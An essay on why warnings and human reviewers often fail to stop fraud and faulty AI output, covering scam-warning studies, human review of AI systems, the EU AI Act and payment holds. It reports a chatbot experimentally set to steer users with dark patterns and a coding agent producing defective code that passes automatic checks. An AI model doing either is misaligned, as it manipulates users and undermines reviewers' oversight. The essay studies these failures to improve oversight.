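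Early studies of web browser warnings found that people often read passive warnings, which appear beside a page without interrupting it, and carried on. Warnings that blocked the page worked better. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which designs that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. It also cites a 2009 study of the warnings browsers show when they cannot confirm a website's identity, in which redesigned warnings still did not prevent every unsafe choice.

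People also respond less to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Someone who has seen many false alarms has a reason to discount the next one, but habituation can set in even if every warning is correct, because the brain pays less attention to anything familiar. More accurate warnings would help reduce the distrust that false alarms cause. Varying a warning's appearance slowed habituation in a 2018 study by Vance and colleagues, which used brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments.

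The timing of a warning also matters. In another brain-imaging study that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe, people were more likely to disregard a security message when it interrupted a task. Showing the same message at a less demanding moment substantially reduced this. A warning has to appear before the person acts, but someone concentrating on something else may dismiss it without taking it in.

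### Warnings read aloud during a phone call

An experiment with spoken warnings seems at first to contradict the idea that people ignore warnings. For *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024), Sharevski, Evans and colleagues recruited 36 legally blind and 36 sighted Americans for an interview about unwanted communication, then cold-called them the day before the interview. A recording offered a lower interest rate or claimed there was a legal case involving the person's Social Security number, and asked them to press 1. A third of the calls had no warning. The rest began with a spoken one, either a short statement that the call was likely a scam or a longer one that also explained why.

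Only two people pressed 1. Both had heard the longer warning, and neither had been fooled. One pressed it because of a problem with a screen reader, the software that reads a phone's display aloud. The other believed the warning and wanted to waste the scammer's time. A researcher who counted only key presses would wrongly conclude that the warnings had caused compliance.

In the interest-rate calls, all ten people who answered and heard a warning hung up, and most gave the warning as a reason. This is good evidence that people can understand and follow a spoken warning during a call. But it does not show that the warnings prevented anyone from complying, because none of the 24 people who received no warning complied either. Even if 5% of people normally press 1, there is about a 29% chance that nobody in a group of 24 would.

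The warnings also had little opportunity to make a difference. Of the 36 interest-rate calls, 20 went to voicemail. Only three people answered a call without a warning, and all three hung up. Most participants were already wary of calls from unknown numbers, so the warnings mainly reached people who did not need them. A better test would use a call that many people believe, such as one in a relative's cloned voice.

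### AI Watchdog

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings about a chatbot's manipulative suggestions, and measured both whether people noticed the manipulation and whether they went along with it. Their 150 American participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an older model. At ten fixed points, the researchers had the chatbot use a "dark pattern", a way of steering people that may work against their interests. It might flatter the user or praise a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. The participant then chose whether to follow its suggestion.

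A separate AI system, represented on screen by an animated dog, monitored the conversation. In two of the five groups, when the system detected a dark pattern, the dog barked, named the type of pattern and asked the participant to reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the warning, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups learned about dark patterns beforehand and saw no warnings during the conversation. Everyone could flag a message they thought was manipulative.

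| Group (30 people each) | Manipulative suggestions followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible warning significantly reduced compliance compared with no help. The published averages imply a reduction of 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 28). The warning that required a reply did not do significantly worse than the dismissible one, so the experiment does not show that requiring a reply is counterproductive.

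The dismissible warning did not measurably increase flagging or awareness. After the tasks, participants rated how present dark patterns had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.12 in the group with the dismissible warning and 3.51 in the group with no help. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed small effects. The warning is unlikely to have raised awareness by more than about 0.3 points, but it could plausibly have increased flagging by up to about six percentage points.

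Flagging is also a doubtful measure of suspicion here, because someone who has just seen the dog bark at a message may see no point in flagging it too. The final rating is harder to dismiss, although by then people may have forgotten individual warnings or decided that the dog was overreacting. About a third of its alerts came at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation.

The warning may have made people reluctant to accept any suggestion, good or bad. The conversations also included choices with no manipulation, which could have tested this, but the paper does not report what people chose in them. The hotel choice is some evidence against this explanation. Half of the group with no help chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of the group with the dismissible warning. General reluctance would not explain why more of the warned group chose the cheaper,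 higher-rated hotel, unless they were picking whatever the chatbot had not recommended.

Participants may also have taken the dog as a hint about what the researchers wanted. They risked no money, since nobody was going to stay in the hotel. The session lasted 30 to 40 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would get used to the barking.

### What awareness scores miss

If the AI Watchdog result holds up, people can change what they do without becoming measurably more suspicious. A warning that briefly interrupts someone might lead them to compare two hotels and choose by price and ratings, without needing to decide that the chatbot was manipulating them. An employer that judged such a warning by asking staff how aware they felt would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

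Quiz scores and training completion rates can rise while losses stay the same. The Swiss employees who knew the rules and fell for all three emails would presumably have done well on a phishing quiz. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people recognised that an AI assistant was steering their shopping and still often chose the product it promoted.

Click rates are closer to what matters, but they depend heavily on which test emails an employer sends, and they fall if staff stop clicking on links altogether, including genuine ones. A fairer test would randomly assign people to groups with or without the training or warning, send both groups the same deceptive and genuine requests, and count both the frauds that succeed and the genuine requests that people refuse or delay. It would also run long enough to see whether the effect fades.

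Such a test could also measure the benefit of protections that don't require suspicion. Ho and colleagues recommend password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. An employee who doesn't realize a login page is fake may still be safe, because the software does not offer the password.

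## Does the finding carry over to people who review AI systems?

Organisations increasingly let AI systems do important work under human oversight, meaning that a person reviews the system's outputs or actions and can stop or correct them. A radiologist might check an AI's reading of a mammogram, or a programmer might approve commands before a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) executes them. Reviewers usually deal with mistakes rather than fraud, but they still have to notice something odd, take it seriously and act on it.

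### Four steps to catching a fault

Oversight that relies on people to flag problems assumes four things:

1. The reviewer notices the anomaly.
2. The reviewer comes to suspect a real fault.
3. The reviewer flags it or stops the action, despite workload and deadlines.
4. Someone acts on the flag.

Suppose reviewers notice 60% of faults, suspect a real problem in 70% of the cases they notice, and flag half of those, and their colleagues act on 90% of the flags. Each step succeeds at least half the time, but together they lead to action on only about one fault in five (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.19).

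These rates are invented, but they show how much the weakest step matters. If colleagues acted on every flag, the catch rate would rise only from 19% to 21%. If reviewers instead flagged everything they suspected, it would double from 19% to 38%.

The multiplication works only if each rate is a share of the faults that got through the previous step. Multiplying average rates from separate studies would probably give too low an answer, because the faults that are easiest to notice also tend to be the easiest to take seriously.

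### Faults that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closest to counting people at each step. The researchers had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent set up to produce faulty code in some tasks. In 71 tasks the defect was silent, meaning the code passed the automatic checks participants had to run. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

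In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The code had a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 56% |
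| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28 (39%).

Most of the failures happened before participants had anything to suspect. They did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, but it was often generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code. They were also often confident when they were wrong, rating their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix.

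Participants usually fixed a defect once they recognised it, which counts against the idea that reviewers see faults and let them through. But they only had to edit a short piece of code, and doing so wouldn't offend anyone or delay a project. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what reviewers do when objecting has those consequences.

Professional developers can make the same mistake about automatic checks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct because the code is difficult to review.

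### Approving by habit

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has traditionally asked users for permission before running commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

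The 97% figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of commands. Users may also reject a plan because they want something different, without suspecting any fault.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was detectable in most cases.

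The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving a bad command, so users with real files at stake might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that the classifier would replace most permission requests by default.

The study did not record whether testers had doubts. The same 13.6% could arise in very different ways:

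- If 60% of testers noticed the command and 70% of those suspected a real danger, only about a third of the suspicious testers blocked it.
- If only 15% noticed it, nearly all of them could have become suspicious and blocked it.

Most reviewers who had doubts may have ignored them, or almost none may have had doubts at all. Asking one question after each approval, such as "Did anything about that command worry you?", would help distinguish these possibilities, although hindsight could distort the answers.

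Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. That looks like habituation, though Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users, even though they let more actions run without individual approval. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, reports that new users interrupt in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. New users let whole sessions run without individual approval about 20% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users may be replacing routine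 approvals with closer attention at moments they consider important. But some interruptions only redirect the agent, so a higher rate does not show that these users catch more faults.

### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can prevent a reviewer from becoming suspicious, or make them abandon a suspicion they already have.

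In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions reduced correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and, less sharply, from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

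Those figures do not show whether the radiologists had doubts. An experiment with pathologists comes closer to showing this, because they gave their own estimates before seeing the AI's advice. They judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that in 560 assessments with AI advice, the pathologists switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

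The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all assessments, but they must be a larger share of the cases in which the AI was wrong and the expert had been right. That share is the fairer measure of how often people give up a correct judgement. The advice may have persuaded even these experts, as the video call reassured the Arup employee, so they may not have acted against a doubt they still held.

People can also trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. Participants followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to follow incorrect advice.

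### Seeing an error and not stopping it

Even a little extra work may deter people from correcting an AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Some may have noticed the errors and left them, while others may have checked less carefully because they knew that finding an error would mean more work.

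Medical simulations provide clearer evidence that people can recognise a fault and fail to stop it. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (2021), Violato, Witschen and colleagues asked 59 trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics to assist a senior doctor, played by an actor, who kept trying to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin while its blood oxygen fell. The students had practised speaking up for a patient's safety in an emergency about three weeks earlier. All of them realised the patient was in danger, but 21 (36%) never directly challenged the doctor.

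These 21 students still spoke up. On average, each offered four suggestions or questions and read out the oxygen level five times. The students who challenged the doctor averaged three of each, but in shorter simulations, so the two groups spoke up at about the same rate. One student who never challenged him directly asked, "Shouldn't the laryngoscope go down her throat?" That would count as flagging if the doctor had been willing to listen. Some students might also have challenged him if they had had more time, since most simulations lasted only a minute or two.

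In *Facing hierarchy*, Garber, Posner and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight trainee obstetricians after a simulation in which a supervisor refused to order an urgent caesarean. Some felt they had done their duty by reporting the facts. One said, "It's my job to maybe inform them of what's happening." *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes another set of obstetric simulations, in which staff with little authority also relied mainly on indirect challenges. Someone reviewing an AI system could do much the same by writing "possible issue" in a log and letting the action proceed.

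People may obey a superior outright rather than hint at their doubts. *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013) reports another simulation, in which most trainee anaesthetists obeyed a supervisor's order to give blood to a patient who had refused it on religious grounds. Most did not question the order even when the team had a less hierarchical structure.

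*A multi-method exploratory study of health professional students’ experiences with compliance behaviours* reports that 91% of surveyed health students said they had at some point followed an authority they believed was wrong. That figure does not show how often they obey when in doubt, because it would include someone who had challenged ten mistaken instructions and followed one.

Training can help. In a simulated emergency, trainee anaesthetists who had learned specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better than those with only general teamwork training (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017, *Challenging authority during an emergency*).

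These simulations apply best to a reviewer whose manager wants the AI's output, such as a bank employee who suspects that a lending model is faulty just as a director is about to announce its launch. They are less relevant to someone who works alone and can reject an output with a click without offending anyone. Direct evidence is missing because studies of AI reviewers have mostly counted the faults that get through, without establishing how many a reviewer had suspected and kept quiet about.

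### When someone does raise the alarm

Alerts can overwhelm the analysts on security teams, so that many get a poor decision or none, a problem called "alert fatigue." The alerts come from software that monitors a company's computers. In one large operation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks, according to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026).

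At that rate, a day with 10,000 alerts contains one real attack. If the analysts have time for 500 alerts and choose them at random, they have a 5% chance of reviewing it. Sorting the alerts by risk improves their chances, but an analyst who expects any given alert to be false will still nearly always be right.

Flags from people may deserve more attention. At a Swiss company, about 18% of the suspicious emails that employees reported, not counting test emails, were phishing or otherwise malicious, so a colleague had good reason to open each report. People who review AI systems might lose that advantage if their employer told them to flag anything unusual.

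Nobody seems to know how often organisations act on reviewers' flags about AI systems. The 90% in the opening example is a guess, and the security figures can't replace it because they describe alerts from software.

### What EU law assumes

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to:

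- monitor the system, including to detect and address anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements do not apply yet. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

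The list covers noticing, suspecting and stopping, but requires only that overseers be able to do these things. Even if a company provides a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, its overseers might still approve nearly every fault. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

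Knowing about automation bias may not do much to prevent it. The Swiss employees who knew the rules about phishing still fell for the test emails. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The organisation using the system largely determines how many cases each reviewer handles and what happens to reviewers who slow the work down.

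In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies and argues that people are largely unable to do what such policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to algorithms that governments should not be using.

Suppose a benefits agency is considering a system that makes 100 serious errors a year. The agency will use it only if reviewers let fewer than 20 through. It assumes that they catch 90% of errors, so it expects 10 to get through and adopts the system. If the reviewers actually catch 19% of them, 81 will get through. Claimants would have been better off if the agency had not counted on the reviewers, because it would not have adopted the system.

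Green's argument is weaker when an organisation would use the system anyway, because catching 19 errors is then better than catching none. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it, which would help distinguish these situations.

### Why reviewers may do better than scam victims

A reviewer has several advantages over someone who receives a fraudulent email. Users often don't think of phishing when an email seems odd, but a reviewer's job is to look for faults, so they should already suspect that an oddity could be one. Reviewers may also have training, and they can object without accusing anyone of lying.

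The cost of objecting may be much lower too. An employee who would lose $100 by refusing a genuine request and $300 by obeying a false one has an action threshold of 25%. If a reviewer's employer expects objections, so that wrongly rejecting a sound output costs the reviewer only $5, and the other loss stays at $300, the threshold falls to about 1.6%.

Some research supports this optimistic view. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their work. When studies did find bias in similar conditions, the evidence for it was much weaker. Thirteen studies are not many,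 though, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were also experts doing a familiar task.

Skill and feedback seem to help as well. In the programming experiment, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became better at revealing defects and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

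People who supervise an AI agent can also stop it without first working out what is wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent, mainly because they often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. This left some tasks unfinished, and participants also paid less attention to parts of the page the agent was not using.

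Reviewers seldom have to deal with a frightened relative, but the simulation by Violato and colleagues suggests that this is not an advantage. For about half of the students, an actor played the patient's distraught sister, who questioned both the student and the doctor. The researchers expected the distraction to make students more obedient, but 25 of 29 students challenged the doctor when the sister was there, compared with 13 of 30 when she was not. The difference was significant only among the respiratory therapy students, but the sister may have reminded them of who would suffer if they kept quiet. A reviewer working through a queue of loan applications gets no such reminder, because they never meet the applicants.

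### Rare faults, deadlines and good explanations

Experiments on reviewers usually contain far more faults than real work does. The AI's suggestions were wrong in 30% of the mammogram cases, and the agent's code was faulty in two thirds of the programming tasks. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the same reviewers would probably miss a larger share of the errors made by a system that was nearly always right.

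One correct task may be enough to make people relax. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a fault exposed by the automatic checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

When faults are rare, it is also harder for an employer to keep rewarding objections. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 20% of sound outputs. If 10 of every 10,000 outputs are faulty, this reviewer will reject eight faulty outputs and about 2,000 sound ones. A manager who sees 250 mistaken objections for every correct one will probably ask for fewer. The reviewer then risks more by objecting and has much the same reason as an office worker to let a modest doubt pass.

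Deadlines have a less consistent effect. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger under time pressure. Those experts had to record an estimate before seeing the advice, but a hurried reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent opinion.

An AI system can also explain its work fluently, which gives a reviewer an innocent explanation for anything odd. Some participants in the programming experiment asked the agent to test its own code or handle unusual cases. That can uncover real defects, but it doesn't verify the code, because the reviewer is still relying on the system under review, like someone who asks a suspicious caller whether the call is genuine.

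Researchers still mostly have to infer how good explanations affect a reviewer's doubts. The closest evidence comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which tested a new interface for checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the interface, people found errors faster and more confidently, but no more accurately. To find out whether explanations lead reviewers to dismiss correct doubts, researchers would have to show people the same faulty output with and without an explanation, and ask what they suspected before they decided whether to approve it.

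## Review designs that do not depend on someone speaking up

In the example of a four-step review process, people noticed most faults, but their organisation acted on only about 19% of them. Making reviewers more alert would help, but the trials of phishing training suggest that this is hard. An organisation can instead require a check on every important action, so that nobody has to be suspicious. It can also make it easier for people who have doubts to stop, or delay the action to give them more time to reconsider.

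### Checking every time

Suppose a company requires its clerks to phone a supplier, on a number already in the company's records, before they change the supplier's bank details. They call whether or not the request looks odd, so a flawless email or a perfect voice clone doesn't help a fraudster avoid the call. If clerks follow the rule 90% of the time and the call exposes 90% of frauds, the rule stops 81% of them, even if no clerk suspects anything. The call is also less insulting than a challenge prompted by suspicion, because every supplier who asks for a change gets one.

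The cost limits how widely a company should apply the rule. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent and each call costs $5 of a clerk's time, 1,000 requests lead to 900 calls, which cost $4,500 and stop 0.81 frauds on average. The rule saves money only if the average fraud would cost more than about $5,600, so it suits large payments and changed bank details but not stationery orders.

Fraud reports from Singapore suggest that such calls would often work. In a common form of business email compromise, fraudsters pose as a known supplier and send new bank details. Victims typically find out when they check with the real supplier or when it chases a late payment, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). Business email compromise of all kinds cost S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The police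 advise companies to teach staff to verify such instructions, but a clerk still has to remember the advice and be willing to ask. The reports can't show how much a compulsory call would save, because companies that checked in time and lost nothing may never have contacted the police.

A call-back rule fails if senior staff can waive it, because fraudsters often impersonate them. It also fails if the fraudster has already changed the phone number in the company's records. Ashraf predicts that as more organisations adopt call-backs, attackers will answer the calls with cloned voices or place AI agents on the numbers that staff expect to call. Nobody has yet tested this prediction, but it is a reason for companies to protect their list of phone numbers as carefully as they protect their money.

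Companies can apply similar rules to AI agents. Software could confirm that a working backup exists before an agent deletes any database, however sensible the deletion looks. In Anthropic's test, an automatic classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. But automatic checks miss problems their designers did not think of, as when the faulty Python code passed all its tests.

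### Code words for families

Families can agree on a code word that a relative must give when asking for money in an emergency. In *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, people who had received scam calls in a familiar cloned voice, and people whose voices the researchers had cloned, suggested this and saw no other immediate defence. The study did not test the idea.

A code word works like the Ferrari executive's question, except that nobody has to think of it during the call. But someone still has to ask for it. A parent who asks only when a voice sounds wrong gains little, because a good clone sounds like the real person. Families need to ask every time, even when the caller is crying.

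A real relative in trouble may forget the code word, and a fraudster can claim to be too frightened to remember it. The safest response in either case is to hang up and call the relative's usual number, which protects against the fraudster without abandoning the relative.

### A second reviewer

Some organisations require two people to approve a large payment or a risky action, and either can refuse. If each reviewer catches 19% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss about 66% (0.81 × 0.81), so together they catch about 34%. The table shows how quickly that advantage can disappear.

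| Assumption | Faults the pair catches |
|---|---|
| Their misses are unrelated | 34% |
| Three quarters of faults look normal to everyone | 24% |
| They miss exactly the same faults | 19% |
| Their misses are unrelated, but each relaxes and catches only 10% | 19% |

In the second row, each reviewer catches 76% of the remaining quarter, which is still 19% of all faults. The last row shows what could happen if each reviewer relies on the other to be careful.

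Reviewers who see the same material are likely to miss the same things. A second approver on the Arup call would have seen the same familiar faces. In work by Wolfe and colleagues, searching in pairs also failed to help people find rare targets.

Adding a second reviewer takes time and raises more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of sound outputs and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will reject 36% of sound outputs. The second reviewer probably adds most by checking in a different way, such as phoning the supplier instead of rereading the invoice. At the least, each should record a decision before seeing the other's.

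### Toyota's stop cord

Workers in Toyota's factories can act on a doubt without accusing anyone. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord, which lights a lamp and calls a supervisor. The line keeps moving to the end of the current job and stops there only if they haven't fixed the problem. Toyota designed the delay to give the supervisor time to help and to keep the workstations in step, according to Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). The supervisor may have only 5 to 30 seconds, according to another Lean Blog article (2026).

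The cord makes it easier for workers to act on a weak doubt. If a worker is wrong, the usual result is a brief visit from a supervisor, whereas stopping the line immediately would hold up everyone on it. The default also favours safety, because the line stops if nobody resolves the problem. A button for reviewing an AI agent could work similarly. The agent would continue working but stop before its next irreversible step unless a colleague had cleared the doubt.

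Installing a cord does not guarantee that workers will pull it. Ford consulted former Toyota staff and trained team leaders to respond to pulls at its new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, but workers there pulled their cords only twice a week. Lean Blog (2007) attributes this to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. A low number of pulls could mean either that workers are keeping quiet or that the plant has few problems, so a company should not take it as a sign of good work.

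The Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* says that pulling the cord is part of the job at Toyota, and argues that people also need to feel safe speaking up and to see problems solved. An employer that wants staff to raise problems this way has to accept many false alarms. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught eight faults and wrongly rejected 2,000 sound outputs, would take up about 167 hours of colleagues' time if each false alarm took five minutes to settle. That is about 21 hours per fault caught, which is worthwhile for a fault that could bankrupt a customer but not for a misspelt heading.

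Requiring approval before anything proceeds, rather than relying on people to object, protects against an absent reviewer but not against one who approves by habit. Users approved nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests, for example. Some of Toyota's machines avoid this problem by detecting faults and stopping by themselves, as Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) describes.

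### Delaying payments in Britain

Banks can give a customer time to reconsider by holding a suspicious payment. Since 30 October 2024, the *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) have let British payment firms delay a payment for longer, up to four business days, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer is acting fraudulently or dishonestly.

This still requires someone to be suspicious, but that is now the bank's job rather than the customer's. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the banks, says they need objective facts to meet the test. An unusual payment is only a reason to start asking questions, according to the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A bank that delays a payment must cover any interest or charges the customer incurs directly, such as a late-payment fee, but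 not wider losses such as a missed investment.

Banks can use the delay to try to talk the customer out of paying. Firms told the FCA that this may be necessary when the customer trusts the fraudster, because if the bank simply refuses the payment, the customer may send the money through another bank.

It is unclear how often the power has prevented fraud. The British government said in June 2026 that the Treasury did not collect data on how many times firms had used it in 2025 or how much fraud they had interrupted (HM Treasury, *Payments*, 2026).

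The best outcome data are for a different policy introduced in the same month, which requires payment firms to reimburse many victims tricked into sending money. The value of these scams over Britain's main instant payment system was about 21% lower in the following year than in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). That is a fall of about £73 million a year, while the extra costs to firms were £44 million to £56 million.

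Payment delays may explain some of the fall, but the evaluation can't separate their effect from that of reimbursement or the other controls firms introduced. One firm that added holds for riskier payments reported losses about 50% below its forecast, but it had also added new detection models and warnings, and the forecast may have been too high.

Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in consumers' behaviour affected the level of fraud, and only 24% of consumers knew about the reimbursement policy, so the improvement probably did not depend on customers becoming more suspicious. The policy split the cost of reimbursement between the firms that send and receive the money, which gave both a stronger reason to stop doubtful payments.

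Some fraud may have moved to cryptocurrency exchanges. Scam payments to these exchanges, which the reimbursement policy does not cover, rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The payments were already rising before the policy began, so the policy may explain only part of the increase.

### Singapore's 24-hour hold

Singapore's major banks use a hold that doesn't require anyone to judge a particular payment suspicious. If digital payments or transfers would take more than half the balance of an account with at least S$50,000 within 24 hours, the bank either rejects the payment that crosses the limit or holds it for 24 hours, and does the same with later ones. Recurring payments and some bills are exempt, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025).

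The association calls the hold a "cognitive break" for victims who authorised the payment themselves. But if the customer does nothing, the bank releases the money automatically. The hold therefore helps someone who was rushed and reconsiders overnight, but not someone who remains convinced.

Honest customers also have to wait. One complained in a newspaper about delays to genuine transfers, and another wanted banks to exempt transfers to a customer's own accounts (Mondo Visione, 2025). The central bank's chairman acknowledged that many transactions that banks flag turn out to be legitimate (MAS, *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework*, 2026).

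People in Singapore lost about S$410.6 million to scams between January and June 2026, 17.9% less than a year earlier. The hold may have contributed to the drop, but the Singapore Police Force also credits many other measures, and losses had begun to fall before the hold started. Police report that victims are still handing over cash and valuables in person, which a hold on digital payments cannot prevent.

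### When the victim refuses to believe it

A 24-hour pause is unlikely to help someone who has trusted a fraudster for years. *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill* (Sun, 2025), a government minister's speech presenting the Singapore bill, describes a 64-year-old woman who sent about S$400,000 to an online boyfriend supposedly working on an oil rig. Her family and the police tried to convince her that it was a scam, but she kept paying, and the police had no power to stop her.

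Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, which took effect on 1 July 2025, lets police order banks to block a person's transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. Police must reasonably believe that the person will send money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect them. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). The person can ask for money for living expenses and can appeal to the police commissioner, but the order remains in force during the appeal.

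Police in Singapore had issued 12 restriction orders by 15 February 2026, and nine were still in force, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026). Police lifted one of the other three because they thought the person was no longer at risk, and the remaining two ended when they reached the maximum length. Whether those two people then sent more money would be a better test of the policy than the number of orders.

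Sun had expected five to ten orders a month, or roughly 38 to 75 by then. Police may have persuaded most victims without an order, or they may have found few victims in time. It is hard to tell which, because when Parliament debated the bill, police did not track how many of their attempts to persuade victims succeeded.

The orders also do not cover cryptocurrency exchanges or electronic wallets. They do restrict joint accounts, which can inconvenience a spouse who has done nothing wrong. Ten of the first 12 people under the orders asked police for money for daily expenses. Banks said that allowing partial limits would require major changes to their systems, so the government decided not to make that a priority.

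### The right to make a bad payment

People normally have a right to spend their own money unwisely. Lim (2025), in *Can the Government Protect People from Themselves?*, supported the bill overall but objected to giving police so much freedom to interfere in private transactions. He wanted to let people opt out in advance or give a trusted friend or relative the power to freeze their payments instead. He also asked whether a freeze would just postpone the loss if the victim remained determined to pay.

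The objection is strongest when the person understands the risk. If someone gambles $30 on a prize they know is probably fake, police have little reason to overrule that choice. But the woman who sent S$400,000 to the supposed oil worker thought she was helping a man she would marry, so she did not choose to give the money to a fraudster.

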